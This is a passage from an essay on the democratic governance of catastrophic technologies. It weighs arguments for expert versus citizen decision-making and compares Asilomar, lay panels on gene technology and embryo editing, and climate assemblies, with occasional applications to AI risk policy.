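They also argue that such values affect recommendations. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) names AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe and does not call for stopping its development. That makes much more sense to someone who would regard a future without such technology as a disaster than to someone who wouldn't. This criticism is somewhat weaker now that ControlAI and others argue for a ban on superintelligence. But when Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the paper as a book chapter, they still wrote that the same approach dominated the field.

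Fear of extinction can also justify extreme measures. Bostrom has discussed a world in which some cheap invention lets almost anyone destroy civilisation, and in which everyone might have to wear a device with cameras and microphones so that the police could intervene in time. Cremer and Kemp reply that governments often keep emergency powers long after the emergency, and cite a study in which more people died in natural disasters when governments used more of these powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. (Governments may also use more powers when they are coping badly for other reasons.)

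They propose that researchers study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethical question of which futures are good, and state their moral assumptions openly. They also propose that policies to reduce the risk go to deliberative assemblies and then "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens".

Cremer and Kemp's argument does little to undermine the aim of preventing human extinction from AI. They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, and people don't have to care about the distant future to object to an AI system that kills everyone now alive. The argument matters more for deciding what people should accept in return for a given cut in the risk, such as how many years of delay to new medicines or how much surveillance of computer users.

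The paper met resistance among effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the research. Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, reports that senior scholars tried to prevent its publication because they feared offending donors. Staff at several funders publicly replied that they welcomed such criticism. Even if the fear was unfounded, researchers who feel it may keep their doubts to themselves, and outsiders will then see more agreement among experts than there is. Dahl's guardians would need the virtue to resist such pressure as well as the knowledge to govern.

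Some readers of Cremer's post found the paper too wide-ranging. One said that its claims often lacked supporting arguments, and noted that it ignored the difficulty of including future generations in democratic decisions. This omission is serious because people not yet born would lose the most from extinction, they can't vote or sit in an assembly, and living citizens may care about them less than some researchers do. Another critic predicted that funding for work on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war would fall if a global assembly controlled philanthropic money. Nobody has tried this, so the prediction is a guess, but it may well be right for causes that most people have never heard of.

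The critic also asked whether citizens should replace experts. Cremer replied that the paper never suggested this. Many countries have held climate assemblies, and these don't aim to replace the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The comparison is good because the IPCC reports the effects of each degree of warming and leaves governments to choose a limit. But the paper proposes more than a second source of advice. If a policy has to wait for citizens' approval, they can veto it, which is harmful when delay is dangerous.

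### Would people give up equal votes to survive?

Porter and Gibbons start from the same worry about extinction but reach a nearly opposite conclusion. They use a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing who they will be or which generation they will belong to. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, including an equal vote for everyone.

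Porter and Gibbons argue that these people would also be desperate to avoid an existential catastrophe, since they might belong to the generation that suffers it. They would know that voters are often ignorant and irrational and that elections reward short-term thinking, so they would doubt that democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible. This would give them a reason not to rule out in advance another system that protects basic freedoms and might do better. Porter and Gibbons don't say which system that is or claim that this reason outweighs all the others, but they want societies to be free to experiment.

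It is hard to deny that people would care about survival, but under Rawls's rules they may rely only on undisputed facts. Porter and Gibbons treat the risks from asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics as undisputed but the risk from misaligned AI as disputed, so their argument does not depend on AI.

Porter and Gibbons's view of democracy's flaws is easier to challenge. In *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, the philosopher Petr Špecián points out that liberal democracies are more peaceful and prosperous than autocracies and protect rights better, and that democracy's critics struggle to name a real regime that is an attractive alternative. Porter and Gibbons answer that courts and civil liberties may deserve more of the credit than voting, and that an untried system might outperform both democracy and autocracy. They compare democracy to a colt with three legs in casts. A gambler who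 sees it hobble past has reason to doubt that it will win every race, even without seeing the other horses.

Almost any system would fail the test of always keeping every risk to a minimum. A gambler who backs the wrong horse loses only his stake, but a society that gives up equal votes may be unable to get them back. Porter and Gibbons themselves count permanent, worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe, so a failed experiment could cause what it was supposed to prevent. They would keep every other liberty in place, but Dahl, following John Stuart Mill, would answer that people are safe from others only so far as they have the power to protect themselves, and that the vote is a large part of that power.

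Experiments might not produce the necessary evidence either. Porter and Gibbons accept that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to learn which system handles it best, so researchers would have to study substitutes, such as how well informed and far-sighted decisions are in general. They could study much of this without taking away anyone's vote. Špecián suggests an online "playground" where people could try new ways of making collective decisions and failures would do little harm.

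Porter and Gibbons define democracy as equal and universal suffrage, so they count rule by randomly selected citizens among the non-democratic systems worth trying. They suspect that randomly chosen chambers and chambers with a duty to future generations would do the most, of the reforms they review, to counter voters' ignorance. They think a chamber that screened out the least informed might do better still. Their argument could therefore support giving more power to assemblies as easily as to experts.

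### Facts, values and acceptable risk

A rule might let a company release an AI model only if the chance that it will cause mass death is below some limit. Specialists are better placed than a random group of citizens to judge whether a given model meets the limit, even if their answer is uncertain. But none of the arguments for expert rule shows that specialists are better judges of how low the limit should be.

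Measuring a risk and choosing a limit for it are hard to separate in practice. Whoever measures the risk has to decide what to count, and someone who counts the loss of a technologically advanced future will get a different total from someone who counts deaths. And nobody can sensibly choose a limit without knowing what meeting it would require. For example, no existing test could show that a model meets a limit of one in a million, even if that limit sounds prudent.

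Even if experts have no special claim to decide which risks are acceptable, an assembly may not have one either. An elected parliament, which voters can remove, could set the limit after hearing from both. It is also unclear which citizens should have a say. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because a nuclear war would kill people in other countries who have no vote on it. An AI system that escaped human control would not be confined to one country either, so British voters, assembly members and scientists would all be accepting a risk for people in Kenya without asking them.

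## Gene technology: scientists, expert committees and lay panels compared

Several arrangements now proposed for AI have already been tried with gene technology. Since the 1970s, biologists have written their own safety rules, expert committees have advised parliaments, and lay panels have judged research that some scientists feared could start an epidemic.

### Asilomar: scientists write their own rules

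Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object that the hybrid might cause cancer in people if it got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

In July 1974 a small committee led by Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that can copy itself. Researchers complied, although they had no legal duty to do so.

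The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the conference in detail. Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued the rules that followed, so he had a stake in how people judged them. The organizers invited about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them scientists, and Berg had the final say on the list. Sixteen reporters could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended.

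The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions to match the estimated risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues set out four levels of containment, ranging from lab coats and a ban on eating or smoking at the bench to air locks and showers on the way out. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments had to wait, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins.

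The organisers wrote the draft statement overnight and put it to a show of hands before lunch on the last day. Four or five people voted against it, including Stanley Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, about seven months after Berg's committee had called for the pause.

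The participants were eminent, but some lacked relevant expertise. When a panel on bacteria presented its proposals, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which of its members had experience with germs that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. According to Fredrickson, the debate also moved too quickly for people to absorb calculations suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. Scientists did not dismiss that hazard until 1977. By Lippmann's distinction between insiders and outsiders, an expert on moving genes between bacteria may be an outsider on epidemics.

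Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this research wisely by themselves and that the public had to take part. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. They also set aside biological weapons, patents and changes to human heredity. One of the few non-scientists there later wrote, in an essay republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, that those at a reunion 25 years on agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because its organisers kept to questions of safety. *A Reset for Bioethics* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and colleagues, 2025) argues that discussion of genome editing should instead cover a wider range of questions and stop putting the science first.

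The rules had a weak claim to normative legitimacy because the people who wanted to do the experiments had set the conditions for doing them. Many outsiders didn't accept the rules either. About five years of hearings, lawsuits and local protests followed, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, none of which became law. But NIH kept the rules largely unchanged until the end of 1978, then relaxed them as evidence of safety came in, and some elements were still in force when Fredrickson wrote. Relaxing the rules for good reasons didn't make them less durable in the sense that matters, because the procedure for setting limits survived.

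NIH could enforce the rules because most of the laboratories depended on its grants. The companies that build frontier AI models have no comparable public funder, so a similar agreement among AI researchers would bind their employers much less.

### The Cambridge review board

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its full guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, residents crowded into City Hall and high-school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land". Two weeks later, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment, P3 and P4. The council also set up a review board, and later extended the moratorium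 by another three months.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had considered a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and few people who knew the subject had an open mind. He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life".

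The members were not chosen by lottery. *One city's concern*, a newspaper article from February 1977, lists several local activists among them, along with a secretary, a doctor, an engineer, an urban planning professor and a former mayor. Sullivan's letter shows that the members also included the city's health commissioner, a public health nurse and a specialist in infectious diseases, who is probably the article's "doctor". The members were lay people mainly in the sense that they didn't do this kind of research. Some of them may have known more about the spread of disease than many people at Asilomar.

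Sullivan asked the board whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. Its members could hire consultants, request laboratory plans and take questions from residents. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra local conditions. They argued in their report that the value of knowledge can't justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept that risk.

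George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Wald, who opposed the research, said its members had done a "highly successful job" of educating themselves. Because his side lost, his praise is better evidence of this than the board's own account would be.

The board largely endorsed the federal rules, but its additions suggest that it did not simply defer to the experts. For example, the city's rules required the universities' safety committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and required safety training for everyone who did the work. Technicians would have been among the first to fall ill after an accident, and none had been consulted at Asilomar.

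The council adopted all the proposals in February. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci first tried to ban the research. When that failed, he joined the other eight members to make the vote unanimous, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Another councillor, Barbara Ackerman, said a ban would only drive scientists to "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. The same objection applies to any country that restricts AI alone.

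The city rules covered all recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, while the NIH guidelines applied only to laboratories with federal funding. A new five-member Biohazards Committee took over supervision. In *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (December 1977), the student reporter Erik Dahl described three former board members advising the committee on how to do its job. Cambridge still requires permits for such work, and it became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Clear rules may have helped, though Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

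### Consensus conferences in Denmark and Britain

Denmark gave lay panels a regular place in national politics. Its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. In 1987 the board held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. A small lay panel questioned experts in public and then wrote its own report.

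The panel opposed public funding for gene technology in animals, and parliament left such projects out of Denmark's first national programme of biotechnology research. This is one of the clearest cases of a legislature doing what a lay panel asked, though it is less certain that the panel influenced the decision. Danish opposition parties often outvoted the government on environmental questions in those years and might have blocked the money anyway.

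The timing and the sponsor both helped. Parliament was about to decide on the research programme, and the panel's report came from a body that parliament had created. An outside group that holds a conference and then looks for a politician to read its report has neither advantage.

Britain copied the method in November 1994, but without its link to parliament. The Science Museum in London organised a conference on plant biotechnology, with money from a public research council that also funded work in the field. Sixteen volunteers spent two weekends preparing and then questioned experts over three days. They gave the technology qualified support and wanted clear labels on genetically modified (GM) food.

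The government had no obligation to respond to the panel, no minister had promised to, and the conference had little visible effect on policy. Within five years, GM food was the subject of a bitter national dispute. One of the main issues was labelling, a problem the panel had identified early and cheaply.

In late 2011 a new government cut the Danish board's funding to save money, and parliament repealed the law that established it. The board became a private non-profit foundation the following year and still runs participation projects for paying clients. It had organised consensus conferences for more than 20 years and was admired abroad, but its budget was small and hardly any voters would have noticed the cut. An assembly on AI that relied on an annual grant would face the same risk.

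### GM Nation and the problem of volunteers

By 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. That summer it paid for a national debate, GM Nation, that anyone could join. Organisers counted about 675 meetings, and roughly 37,000 people returned a feedback form. More than half of them said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and only 8 per cent said they would be happy to eat GM food.

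If those people had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been tiny:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 37,000) ≈ 0.005, or half a percentage point

The independent evaluators, led by the sociologist Tom Horlick-Jones, found that people with strong views on GM food were much more likely to take part in the debate. Collecting another 37,000 forms in the same way would not have corrected this bias. In the evaluators' own survey of the general public, a little over a third of people opposed GM food, fewer than one in six supported it, and many of the rest had no firm view. The evaluators concluded that the debate had probably overstated outright opposition, though they also found that doubts about GM food were widespread.

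The organisers knew about this danger and also recruited 77 people who were not already involved in the issue into ten small groups that each met twice. These groups were the deliberative part of the exercise, and they got far less attention than the forms.

Participants also lacked information that was about to appear. The government had commissioned a scientific review to run alongside the debate, but it came out days after the debate closed. Results from large farm trials followed in October, showing that growing two of the GM crops was worse for wildlife than growing conventional ones, and that growing GM maize was better. This evidence could have swayed undecided people in either direction.

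In March 2004 ministers rejected a general ban and conditionally approved one variety of GM maize. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. For the next two decades nobody grew GM crops commercially in Britain. Opponents got much of what they wanted, but mostly because retailers and shoppers had turned against GM food before the debate began. A 2023 law relaxed the rules in England for gene-edited plants and animals whose changes could also have come from traditional breeding.

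### Warnock and mitochondrial donation

British policy on human embryos has been much more settled, though people disagree about it at least as deeply. After the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee, which sat from 1982 to 1984, was made up of experts, but not of people who wanted to do the research. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and a leading developmental biologist, Anne McLaren.

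The majority recommended allowing scientists to study embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. McLaren could tell the others when this happened, but they couldn't learn from biology whether it mattered morally. Three members opposed all research on embryos. The 14-day rule was a compromise, with the practical advantage that a limit set in days is easy to check.

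Parliament nearly banned embryo research in 1985, when the Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that failed only because its opponents used up the time available. Scientists and patients then spent five years lobbying MPs. They founded a campaign group called Progress and pointed out that embryo research could help families avoid serious inherited diseases. In April 1990 the Commons backed research up to 14 days by 364 votes to 193. So persuading elites was also part of this success. It worked on a subject where parties let MPs vote as they liked, and where MPs already had a detailed proposal from people they had reason to trust.

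The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), whose chair may not be a doctor or an embryo researcher. The 14-day limit has stayed in place through every change of government since. In late 2024 the HFEA proposed extending it to 28 days, because scientists can now keep embryos alive for longer. That would require a new law, and so another debate in parliament.

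Parliament used a similar process for mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF that lets some women avoid passing on a serious disease. Doctors replace the faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with healthy ones from a donor's egg. The child inherits a small amount of the donor's DNA, and daughters can pass it on. An expert panel reviewed the technique's safety several times from 2011, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, studied the ethics. In 2012 the HFEA ran a public consultation that combined deliberative workshops, a representative survey, open meetings and an online questionnaire.

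The methods produced different results. People in the workshops and the survey were broadly in favour, while those who chose to fill in the questionnaire were noticeably more hostile. The HFEA told ministers there was general support. If it had relied on the questionnaire alone, as a government department with a small budget might, it would have had trouble justifying that claim.

In February 2015 the Commons approved the technique by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords followed. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births. Specialists assessed safety, the consultation explored what people would accept, and elected politicians decided. The process was slow, with about four years between the first safety review and the vote, and another two before the first clinic licence.

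### Lay panels on genome editing

Genome editing lets scientists change DNA at a chosen point. If they edit an embryo that becomes a baby, later generations can inherit the change. British law forbids such editing. In September 2022 a citizens' jury met for four days near Cambridge, England, to discuss whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should consider changing the law to allow it for serious genetic conditions.

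Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes a jury drawn from people with personal or family experience of genetic disease, rather than from the general public. A network of patient groups advertised for volunteers, and the organisers picked 24 of the 95 who were eligible, partly at random. Three jurors, all Black British people with sickle cell disease or a related blood disorder, then fell ill, so 21 took part. The organisers had aimed for half the jurors to be from ethnic minorities, but 13 of the final 21 were White British.

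Jurors had to assume that gene editing would one day work perfectly, with no accidental changes to other genes. This removed safety, the subject Asilomar had kept to, and left a question about values that the jurors were well qualified to discuss. But it also meant that their conclusions depended on a level of precision that editing may never reach. An AI assembly that had to assume perfectly controllable systems would likewise skip the main point in dispute, which is whether such control is possible.

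At the end, 17 jurors said that the government should consider changing the law, and four did not. But Curato, Parry and van Dijk write in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* that all the jurors supported considering it. Two of the four were leaning towards yes, and the other two thought a change might be acceptable in future but not now. The discrepancy arises because the question asked about any circumstances, so even "maybe one day" was literally a yes. Some jurors complained during the event that the wording made it very hard to say no, and the results support their complaint. Asking whether to change the law within five years would have separated the jurors more clearly.

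The jurors' 15 recommendations are more informative than the vote. The jurors wanted editing only where no alternative existed, free treatment through the health service, and protection for families who refused it. They also rated their views on an 11-point scale, where the top two points meant that the government should be debating a change in the law now. Five jurors chose those points on the third day, and 13 did on the fourth. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this shift came from argument and how much from the mood in the room, although at least the day-three vote was anonymous.

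Curato and colleagues found that jurors generally considered the process fair. But when jurors from ethnic minorities raised unequal access to healthcare, the discussion at their tables tended to move on. A facilitator noticed that one juror was making this argument alone, and two of the organisers then raised it in front of everyone. This helped, but it also meant that the organisers were deciding which arguments needed support.

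The evaluation was independent in the sense that the evaluators had no part in designing the jury. However, Curato disclosed that she was helping to lead a project for a global citizens' assembly on the same subject. She had also co-written the proposal for that assembly with the jury's leader, Anna Middleton, and its designer, Simon Burall. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it is still a reason to want outside evaluators.

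No regulator or minister had commissioned the jury, so nobody had to respond to it. Academic critics have likened it to a lobbying campaign, because a well-funded genomics organisation brought together the patients most likely to want the technology. That criticism seems partly unfair, since the speakers included a disability scholar who argued against embryo editing and representatives of two religions, and some jurors worried that the technology would make their own lives seem less valuable. But the result shows only what a group of affected families thought, and can't be taken as the view of the whole country.

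An Australian jury of 23 people, which met in Canberra for four days in June 2021, came closer to a cross-section of the public. The organisers first interviewed people to find the main views on genome editing, then chose members who reflected both the population and those views. The jury's question was also more open: under what conditions might human genome editing be acceptable? The majority supported it for relieving suffering, under firm regulation, but wanted much more research and public discussion before anyone made changes that children could inherit. These views were close to what scientific and policy bodies had already recommended.

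Between October 2021 and January 2022, French public bodies responsible for medical ethics and research held a looser set of discussions in six regions about gene editing in plants, animals and people. The organisers set no specific question and did not seek a representative sample, and about 68 per cent of the 184 participants were students. Some participants doubted that citizens could influence policymakers. The discussions probably taught the students a good deal, but they produced nothing specific for politicians to accept or reject.

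In all three countries, most participants accepted medical uses with strict limits and worried about unfair access or discrimination. This agreement is encouraging because the designs differed so much. But the panels also heard from similar kinds of experts, which could explain the agreement.

### Across borders: the IUCN and a global assembly

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members are governments and non-governmental organisations, held what it called a citizens' assembly on synthetic biology. IUCN (2024) describes a lottery for 16 places, two for each region of the world, with equal numbers of governments and other organisations. Ten of the organisations drawn declined and were replaced. Each organisation that accepted chose its own representative. The 15 people who attended the final meeting included officials from the US State Department and several environment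 ministries.

The panel had 15 members, the size of a small jury. They trained for a week in Nairobi, deliberated for a week in Bangkok and voted anonymously on every recommendation. The lottery and the deliberation were both genuine, but the lottery drew from a list of organisations rather than from the general public, which makes this a stakeholder meeting with random selection.

It was still a sensible design for its purpose. IUCN's members were due to vote on a policy in 2025, and a few very vocal members on each side had dominated the argument. A lottery brought in some of what IUCN called the "silent majority". Only the name is misleading, because a reader who saw "citizens' assembly" in a headline would wrongly think the public had backed the recommendations.

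A truly global assembly on genome editing is so far only a proposal. In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2020) suggest recruiting at least 100 people from around the world by stratified lottery. Participants would meet for a week or more, with interpreters, and first consider whether there should be global principles for regulating the technology at all.

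Their main argument is that no elected body represents the world's population, so global rules need some other source of legitimacy. They add that experts' knowledge gives them no special right to choose values for everyone else, and that randomly chosen citizens can weigh the arguments more openly than campaigners who have already taken sides. They hope the assembly's report, which would have no legal force, would influence the United Nations, national governments and public debate, especially if the assembly met just before international negotiations.

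The proposed global assembly would fill a gap, but its 100 members can't represent eight billion people in any statistical sense, and most of the world would never hear of them. The assembly also depends on governments letting organisers run an honest lottery on their territory. Organisers expected it to meet in 2024, but it did not.

### Why the cases are not a controlled comparison

It is tempting to rank these methods by their results. The cases differ in too many ways at once for that:

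| Case | Who took part | Main question | Who was waiting for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Invited scientists | How to do the research safely | NIH |
| Cambridge board, 1976–77 | Residents the city manager chose | Whether the research endangered the city | City council |
| Danish conference, 1987 | Small lay panel | Gene technology in industry and farming | Parliament |
| British conference, 1994 | 16 volunteers | Plant biotechnology | Nobody in government |
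| GM Nation, 2003 | Anyone who wished | GM crops and food | Ministers |
| Warnock committee, 1982–84 | 16 appointed members | Fertility treatment and embryo research | Ministers, then parliament |
| UK jury, 2022 | 21 people affected by genetic disease | Whether ever to consider embryo editing | Nobody in government |

Whether a decision-maker was waiting for the advice (last column) seems to predict uptake better than the type of participant does. The Cambridge board, the Danish panel and Warnock's committee of appointed experts all influenced decisions. Lay people in 1994 and 2022 had no decision-maker waiting and had little visible effect. But politicians may commission advice mainly when they are already inclined to act, in which case the commission doesn't cause the uptake.

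The groups were not independent of each other either. Members of the Cambridge board had the NIH guidelines from the start, and those guidelines grew out of Asilomar. So their agreement with the scientists doesn't show that a lay group would have designed the same safeguards on its own.

There is also no good way to score the groups' judgements about danger. None of the epidemics feared in 1975 has happened, perhaps because the precautions worked, but later research suggests that the risk was always small. If so, a group that had allowed the experiments without restrictions would have looked just as wise. These cases show how different groups behave when they fear a catastrophe, but not which group would prevent one if a technology really could cause it.

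The consultation on mitochondrial donation comes closest to a fair test, since the HFEA put one proposal to different groups at about the same time. But those groups were all members of the public, who were either randomly surveyed, specially recruited or self-selected. Nobody gave a panel of experts the same question, evidence and amount of time.

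## Climate assemblies: what they proposed and what governments did

Climate assemblies resemble one another much more than the gene technology panels did. There have been about 20 national and more than 170 local assemblies, mostly in Europe. Because their design varies less than the political conditions they face, they are a better test of when governments act on an assembly's advice.

### Where climate resembles AI risk

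Climate policy imposes costs now for benefits that come decades later, many of them for people not yet born. Some powerful companies stand to lose from it, and lawmakers depend on technical evidence they can't check. AI risk policy shares all three features, though the harm from AI could come much sooner.

Elected politicians tend to handle such problems badly. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer 2026) reviews research showing that politicians put off costly reforms and avoid decisions for which voters might blame them. Robert Habeck, Germany's vice chancellor until 2025, complained that his colleagues could discuss these problems calmly but couldn't get them "across the political finish line", because somebody always asked about the media, the next party congress or the next state election. Assembly members don't have to worry about any of these.

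Climate assemblies are an imperfect model for assemblies on AI risk. They can start from the IPCC's largely agreed account of the science, while AI specialists disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Governments can also set a climate assembly a numerical target in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI risk has no comparable unit. Many climate measures cost households money directly, so ministers want to know what voters will tolerate. Rules for frontier AI would fall first on a few companies, whose resistance may matter more than the public's. Governments planning for a 2030 climate target can wait nine months for an assembly to finish, but that may be too long for a decision on AI.

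For these reasons, evidence about how governments treat an assembly's advice probably carries over to AI better than evidence about what the members advise.

### What six assemblies recommended

Pfeffer and eight co-authors compared every policy recommendation from six climate assemblies with what the government was already doing when the assembly began. Five assemblies were national (France, the United Kingdom, Scotland, Germany and Austria) and one was in Berlin. Two coders judged each recommendation using 410 documents, such as laws, strategies and official responses. They called a recommendation more ambitious if it asked for a new measure or a stronger version of an existing one, and less ambitious if it was clearly weaker or narrower than existing policy. If the difference was vague, minor or only a matter of wording, they counted the two as equal.

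Of the recommendations, 328 (67 per cent) went further than government policy, 132 (27 per cent) roughly matched it and one fell short. The coders couldn't judge the other 29. The one that fell short came from the German assembly, which rejected carbon capture and storage technology in favour of peatlands and forests. The categories add up to 490, although the study usually gives its total as 488. The sum is the safer figure, and the percentages are the same either way.

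The 67 per cent of proposals classed as "more ambitious" were not all radical. They include an Austrian proposal to renovate all homes by 2030, but also a Scottish one to make people more aware of the benefits of living locally. The scale also doesn't account for what members left out, so an assembly isn't marked down for avoiding a strong but unpopular measure. The French members, for example, declined to propose a national carbon tax, although many of the experts who addressed them favoured one.

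The remit probably also explains part of the result. People asked for solutions to the climate crisis are unlikely to suggest doing less about it. Finland asked its climate jury to assess the government's proposals, and told members less about how serious the crisis was. According to Pfeffer, that jury was less ambitious. An AI assembly asked how to prevent a loss of control would almost certainly go further than current policy, because most governments have few binding rules on frontier AI.

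### How to tell whether an assembly changed anything

The easiest way to measure how many of an assembly's recommendations were taken up is to ask the government. Berlin's government said it had fully or partly taken up 43 of its assembly's 47 recommendations. Researchers more often compare the recommendations with later policy and count the matches. Both methods credit an assembly with measures the government would have taken anyway.

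Pfeffer's team asked instead whether each policy decision would have been identical if the assembly had never met. They compared documents from before and after, and put the question directly to 76 people with inside knowledge, including ministry officials and members of parliament. The coders then considered how likely the evidence would be if the recommendation had mattered, and how likely if it hadn't. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

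odds that it mattered, given the evidence = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if it mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it didn't)

Suppose an assembly recommends compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents and a law later requires it. A researcher initially puts the probability that the assembly made the difference at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. A minister then calls the law a response to the assembly. Ministers like to say such things, so the chance of this might be 90 per cent if the assembly mattered and 75 per cent if it didn't. The ratio of these chances is only 1.2, so the probability rises to 23 per cent. Suppose instead that an official who opposed the law admits it would have failed without the assembly. If the chance of this admission is 40 per cent when the assembly mattered and 4 per cent when it didn't, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises from 20 to 71 per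 cent.

The coders weighed the evidence by judgement, without writing down numbers like these. In most cases, they treated a government's claim to have followed a recommendation as extremely weak evidence. They recorded the effect of 62 recommendations as highly uncertain because neither explanation was clearly better.

| Assembly | Who set it up | Members | Budget | Recommendations that changed a decision |
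|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | Government | 150 | €4.5 million | 48 (33%) |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | 108 | £520,000 | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and government | 105 | £1.4 million | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society | 160 | €1.9 million | 0 |
| Austria, 2022 | Citizens and government | 100 | €2 million | 1 (1%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens and government | 100 | €450,000 | 2 (4%) |

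About 10 per cent of the recommendations (51) changed a decision. If the 62 whose effect was uncertain also did, the share would be 23 per cent. Outside France, the study found an effect for fewer than 1 per cent of recommendations.

Governments had ignored or rejected somewhat more than half of the recommendations that had no effect. The rest added little to existing or upcoming policies. Pfeffer's team think organisers could reduce this waste by involving policymakers more, so that members know what is already under discussion. That would matter even more for AI, where members could easily spend a weekend drafting a rule that is already in a bill.

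The recommendations that had an effect mostly helped people who already wanted to act. In 29 cases they added substance to a plan, and in 29 they encouraged policymakers or sped up work in progress. Eight introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered, and seven broke a deadlock. Some did more than one of these. The team found no recommendation that stopped a planned policy or reversed a government's position.

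This pattern resembles Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, in which lobbyists help their allies. One French official told the researchers the assembly let the ecology ministry win arguments it would probably have lost to the economy ministry. On this record, an assembly is unlikely to change the mind of a government that has already rejected a ban on superintelligence, but it could strengthen officials arguing for mandatory testing.

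The interviews are the study's main strength but also a weakness. The researchers recruited only 76 of the more than 450 experts they approached, and had only 14 interviews to cover almost 150 French recommendations. Officials may misjudge what would have happened without the assembly, or give it credit because they liked it.

### The French Convention

In 2018 a rise in French fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests, some of them violent. President Emmanuel Macron responded the next year by announcing the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. A team of lawyers helped turn their ideas into draft legislation.

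Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention* (2021) explains that this was never quite possible, because only parliament can pass laws in France and the prime minister's official letter committed the government only to a public response. The promise was also ambiguous, since it could mean that the government would adopt the proposals as they stood, or only that members should write them in a form ready for adoption.

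Macron rejected three proposals: a tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, and a line in the constitution's preamble putting the environment above other rights. According to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*, he committed to implementing the other 146. When critics later accused him of breaking his word, he replied that being written by 150 citizens didn't make a text "the Bible or the Koran".

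In July 2021 Parliament passed a climate and resilience law that the government had drafted from the Convention's work, but it weakened many of the proposals. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The final limit was two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. The members also proposed that half of all products be sold without packaging by 2030. The consultancy Carbone 4 notes that the government's bill instead asked larger shops to give 20 per cent of their floor space to such sales.

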